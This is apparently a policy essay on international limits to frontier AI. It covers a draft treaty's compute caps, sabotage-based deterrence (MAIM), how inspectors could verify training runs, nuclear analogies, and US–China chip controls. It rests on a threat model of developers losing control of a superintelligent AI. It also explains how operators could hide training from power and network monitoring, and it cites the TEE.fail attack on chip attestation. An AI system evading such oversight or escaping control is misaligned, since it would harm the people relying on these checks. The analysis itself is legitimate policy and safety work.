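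They start from the belief that developers who built such a system with present methods would probably lose control of it, and that everyone might die as a result. They also think nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce it. A safe limit therefore has to be well below today's largest runs. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these limits:

| Size of training run | Treatment under the draft | Example of a model that size |
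|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed | GPT-2 (2019) |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if declared and monitored | Llama 3 8B (2024) |
| Above 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^23 for training added to an existing model | Banned | DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4 |

The draft's ban starts at a tenth of the training compute that triggers legal duties in the EU. Grok 4 used about 500 times the draft's limit.

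The draft also requires owners to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to a registered site that inspectors can monitor. Measured by TPP, a single server with eight of Nvidia's B200s is over that limit. The reason for setting it so low is clear from the time a small cluster would need. At 40 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s do:

16 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second

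Sixteen H100 chips would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could do it in 29 days, so the cap on training would be hard to enforce unless inspectors also knew where the chips were.

Inspectors would supervise chip factories too, so that new chips went only to registered sites. If a country refused to cooperate, members could respond with measures ranging from trade restrictions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military force.

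Better algorithms are the main technical threat to the plan because they would let developers train more capable models without exceeding the cap, a problem that has already weakened the EU's threshold. Scher and colleagues propose letting the treaty's technical body change the thresholds and banning research that makes training more efficient or helps developers evade monitoring.

That ban may be harder to accept than the caps. An algorithm is harder to detect than a chip because it can be a few lines on a whiteboard, so governments would have to interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to find out who was working on what. They would also have to restrict what scientists may publish. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear secrecy as a precedent. That precedent is fair for a few weapons laboratories, but AI researchers work in thousands of companies and universities.

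Other critics reject the treaty's premise, arguing that if superintelligence is far away or controllable, the world would give up better medicines and other benefits for nothing. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and resume development later, whereas extinction would be permanent. The dispute is mostly about how likely such a catastrophe is. No trial can settle that, although trials with volunteers can test how much a model helps with laboratory work.

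The authors accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They thought its limits would be enough if governments adopted them immediately, but warned that further progress could make those limits less effective. Developers have since made much stronger models, including some whose weights anyone can download. A cap on new training would not stop a criminal who already has a copy of GLM-5.3 from using it, so the draft treaty would do far more to address future superintelligence than to address current misuse.

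### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. No country would try to build a superintelligence on its own, they say, because it would expect others to sabotage the project.

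"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, describes how states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying on the project and then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre.

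The argument holds only if several things are true. A rival must believe that another country's superintelligence would leave it helpless, because the owner would either dominate everyone or lose control of it. The rival must see the project coming in time and be able to stop it without unacceptable losses. The country it attacks must then give up or negotiate instead of starting a war.

Detecting a rival's AI project in time may be the hardest part of deterring it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a government might miss a breakthrough, or mistake harmless work for one and attack without cause. DeepSeek's R1 surprised many officials even though the company had published papers. Satellite images wouldn't show what was being trained in a large data centre.

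Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that governments can also get information from spies and hackers, since AI companies are poorly protected, and that a threat can deter even if the line that triggers it isn't perfectly sharp. They would watch above all for AI systems that take over AI research, because those systems could then improve themselves faster than outsiders could react. That line made more sense when AI did little of the research. AI now does more of it each month, so a rival has no obvious point at which to act.

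Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the nuclear analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike first to prevent something that might happen. Sabotage might fail if a country spread its chips over many protected sites.

The history of sabotage supports their doubts. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. A bombed data centre would cost far more to replace, but its engineers would still know their methods and might have a copy of the weights elsewhere. Sabotage delays a project, so MAIM works only if both sides expect the attacks to continue as long as the project does.

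Hendrycks and his co-authors say that rivals already have the means and the motive for sabotage, so governments should reduce the danger rather than deny it. They recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and telling rivals in advance which projects would provoke an attack. They also favour transparency about what data centres are doing. These precautions are sensible, but a government that wants to convince a rival that its data centre is harmless needs much the same inspections as a treaty would require.

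### How inspectors could check

Inspectors would start with a register of chips. Factories would report the identity number of every chip they made, owners would report each sale, move or breakdown, and inspectors would visit random sites to check the installed chips against the register. Location checks like those proposed for export enforcement could keep the register up to date. For older chips, inspectors would compare owners' declarations with manufacturers' sales records.

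Even small errors in the register would matter. If it missed 1 per cent of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025, about 200,000 chips would be unaccounted for. If those were all H100s in one place, running at 40 per cent of full speed, they could reach the MIRI cap in three and a half hours. Because of smuggling, no government could compile an accurate register today.

Inspectors must next find undeclared sites. Satellite images and electricity records should be enough to find a cluster of 20,000 H100s, but a cluster of 1,000 draws only about 1.25 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories. Inspectors would probably need a tip from an employee or a supplier's invoice to find the smaller cluster.

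At a declared site, an electricity meter shows how much power the chips are using, which puts an upper limit on the computation they could have done. Changes in power use may also indicate whether the chips are training a model or running a chatbot. During training, thousands of chips calculate and pause together, so power use jumps up and down, while a chatbot's power use rises and falls with its users' daily activity. An operator can hide the training pattern by running useless calculations during the pauses.

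Monitoring the network is more promising, because training needs so much traffic between chips. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one full set of changes to the weights, at two bytes per weight, is 810 gigabytes. Suppose inspectors divide a data centre into small groups of chips and allow only one gigabit per second between them:

810 gigabytes ÷ 0.125 gigabytes per second = 6,480 seconds

One exchange would take almost two hours, and an ordinary training run needs hundreds of thousands of them. The same cable could carry about 30 million tokens of text a second, so the groups could still answer users.

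However, developers are finding ways to train models with less network traffic. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, let groups of chips train together with 500 times less communication. Reinforcement learning poses a different problem because the chips spend most of their time generating attempted answers, which looks like serving customers. Inspectors would have to set the limit on network speed low and revise it often.

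In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors could find out what the chips computed by repeating some of the work. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights they were working on, and the developer would hand over a record of the training run. Inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the record and rerun randomly chosen parts of the training.

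They wouldn't need to check every chip. If 1 per cent of the chips at a site did undeclared training, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Inspections would be difficult because neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek would give its weights and training data to the other country's inspectors. They would need a sealed computer that could rerun a company's computations and report only whether the results matched. Each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the computer, which would also have to allow for tiny rounding differences between chips.

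The chips could also keep a signed log of their work, or stop unless they received a fresh licence every few weeks. Nvidia's recent chips can already sign a statement about the software they are running, but they were not designed to resist attacks by their owners. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to steal the secret keys used to sign such statements from server processors. The researchers could then forge evidence that a job was running on protected Nvidia chips, and a government could spend far more on an attack than they did.

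Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed these methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND report. They found that states could eventually use six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. But engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

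Two governments that wanted an agreement now could start by counting chips at large declared sites, metering their power and interviewing staff. These checks would probably expose a secret run on the scale of Grok 4. They would be much less reliable at detecting a run just above 10^24 FLOP, the kind inspectors would most need to catch under the MIRI draft.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

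The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance by tracking a scarce input, nuclear material. It treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Its inspectors weigh material, seal containers and install cameras to detect whether that much has gone missing. AI chips are similar in that few factories can make them and anyone using many of them needs a conspicuous building.

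But chips in a crate are harder to detect than uranium, which emits radiation that instruments can pick up. Reactor fuel also needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, which takes time and equipment, whereas an operator can switch a chip from answering customers to banned training by loading another program. And a thief can copy stolen model weights without limit, which isn't possible with a stolen bomb.

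Nuclear inspection has also failed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at sites the IAEA regularly visited, and it went undetected because inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency gained wider powers to look beyond what countries declared. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. An AI treaty might give less warning, since a country that expelled the inspectors could start a banned training run the same day on chips it already had.

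Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow suggest that inspections can protect secrets. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Mauricio Baker concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments prepared in advance by developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and starting a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly in a crisis. Nuclear inspectors had decades to improve their methods, but AI inspectors would have to keep up with developers who replace their chips every few years.

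### Denying chips while asking for limits

The United States tightened its rules on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, and that American developers needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the improvement in relations.

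A government can restrict a rival's access to technology while negotiating limits with it. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, yet the United States signed a nuclear arms control treaty with the Soviets in 1972. Export controls on chips might help negotiations with China, because the United States could offer to relax them in exchange for concessions, and because an agreement would be easier to verify if China had fewer chips to count.

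But the Soviet Union signed when it had roughly as many long-range missiles as the United States. China has far less computing power than the United States, and a freeze on chips would make that gap permanent. A cap on training would be better for China. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's data centre at Horinger could reach 10^24 FLOP in about half a day, so both countries could train models up to the limit, and the United States would give up more. Beijing might accept a cap more readily than Washington. American companies would still have an advantage in running models, because they own more chips.

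A treaty becomes harder to verify the longer US export controls on chips last. The controls have pushed Huawei to build its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories whose output outsiders can now only estimate. Chinese companies would also have to disclose their smuggled chips, which they would be unlikely to do without an amnesty. A serious American offer would probably have to include an amnesty, along with some relaxation of the controls in return for inspections.

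### Does the race itself add to the danger?

Bessent has said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026). People who believe this will take risks to avoid coming second. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out the consequences in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), using a simple mathematical model of teams racing to build a powerful AI.

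Each team chooses a level of precaution between 0, which makes disaster certain if that team wins, and 1, which prevents it. Precaution slows a team down by the same amount. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, and at 1 the team thinks that as bad as a disaster. With two teams that know each other's strength, the one behind can let the leader win, or drop enough precautions to overtake. The leader stays in front only if it limits its own precautions:

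leader's precaution = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's precaution is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, precaution rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody can measure enmity or know exactly how much precaution slows a developer.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that sees a close rival takes fewer safety precautions. In the US–China dialogue, sharing methods for testing a model seems safe, but sharing the results calls for care because it could show each side how close the other is.

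Both sides of the argument over chips can use the formula, since talks that build trust would reduce enmity and chip controls would lengthen the American lead. But a longer lead over China improves safety only if American developers use the extra time for precautions, and they are also racing each other. About a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a model roughly as good at hacking. With a domestic competitor that close, Anthropic would have little time for extra testing even if China had no chips.
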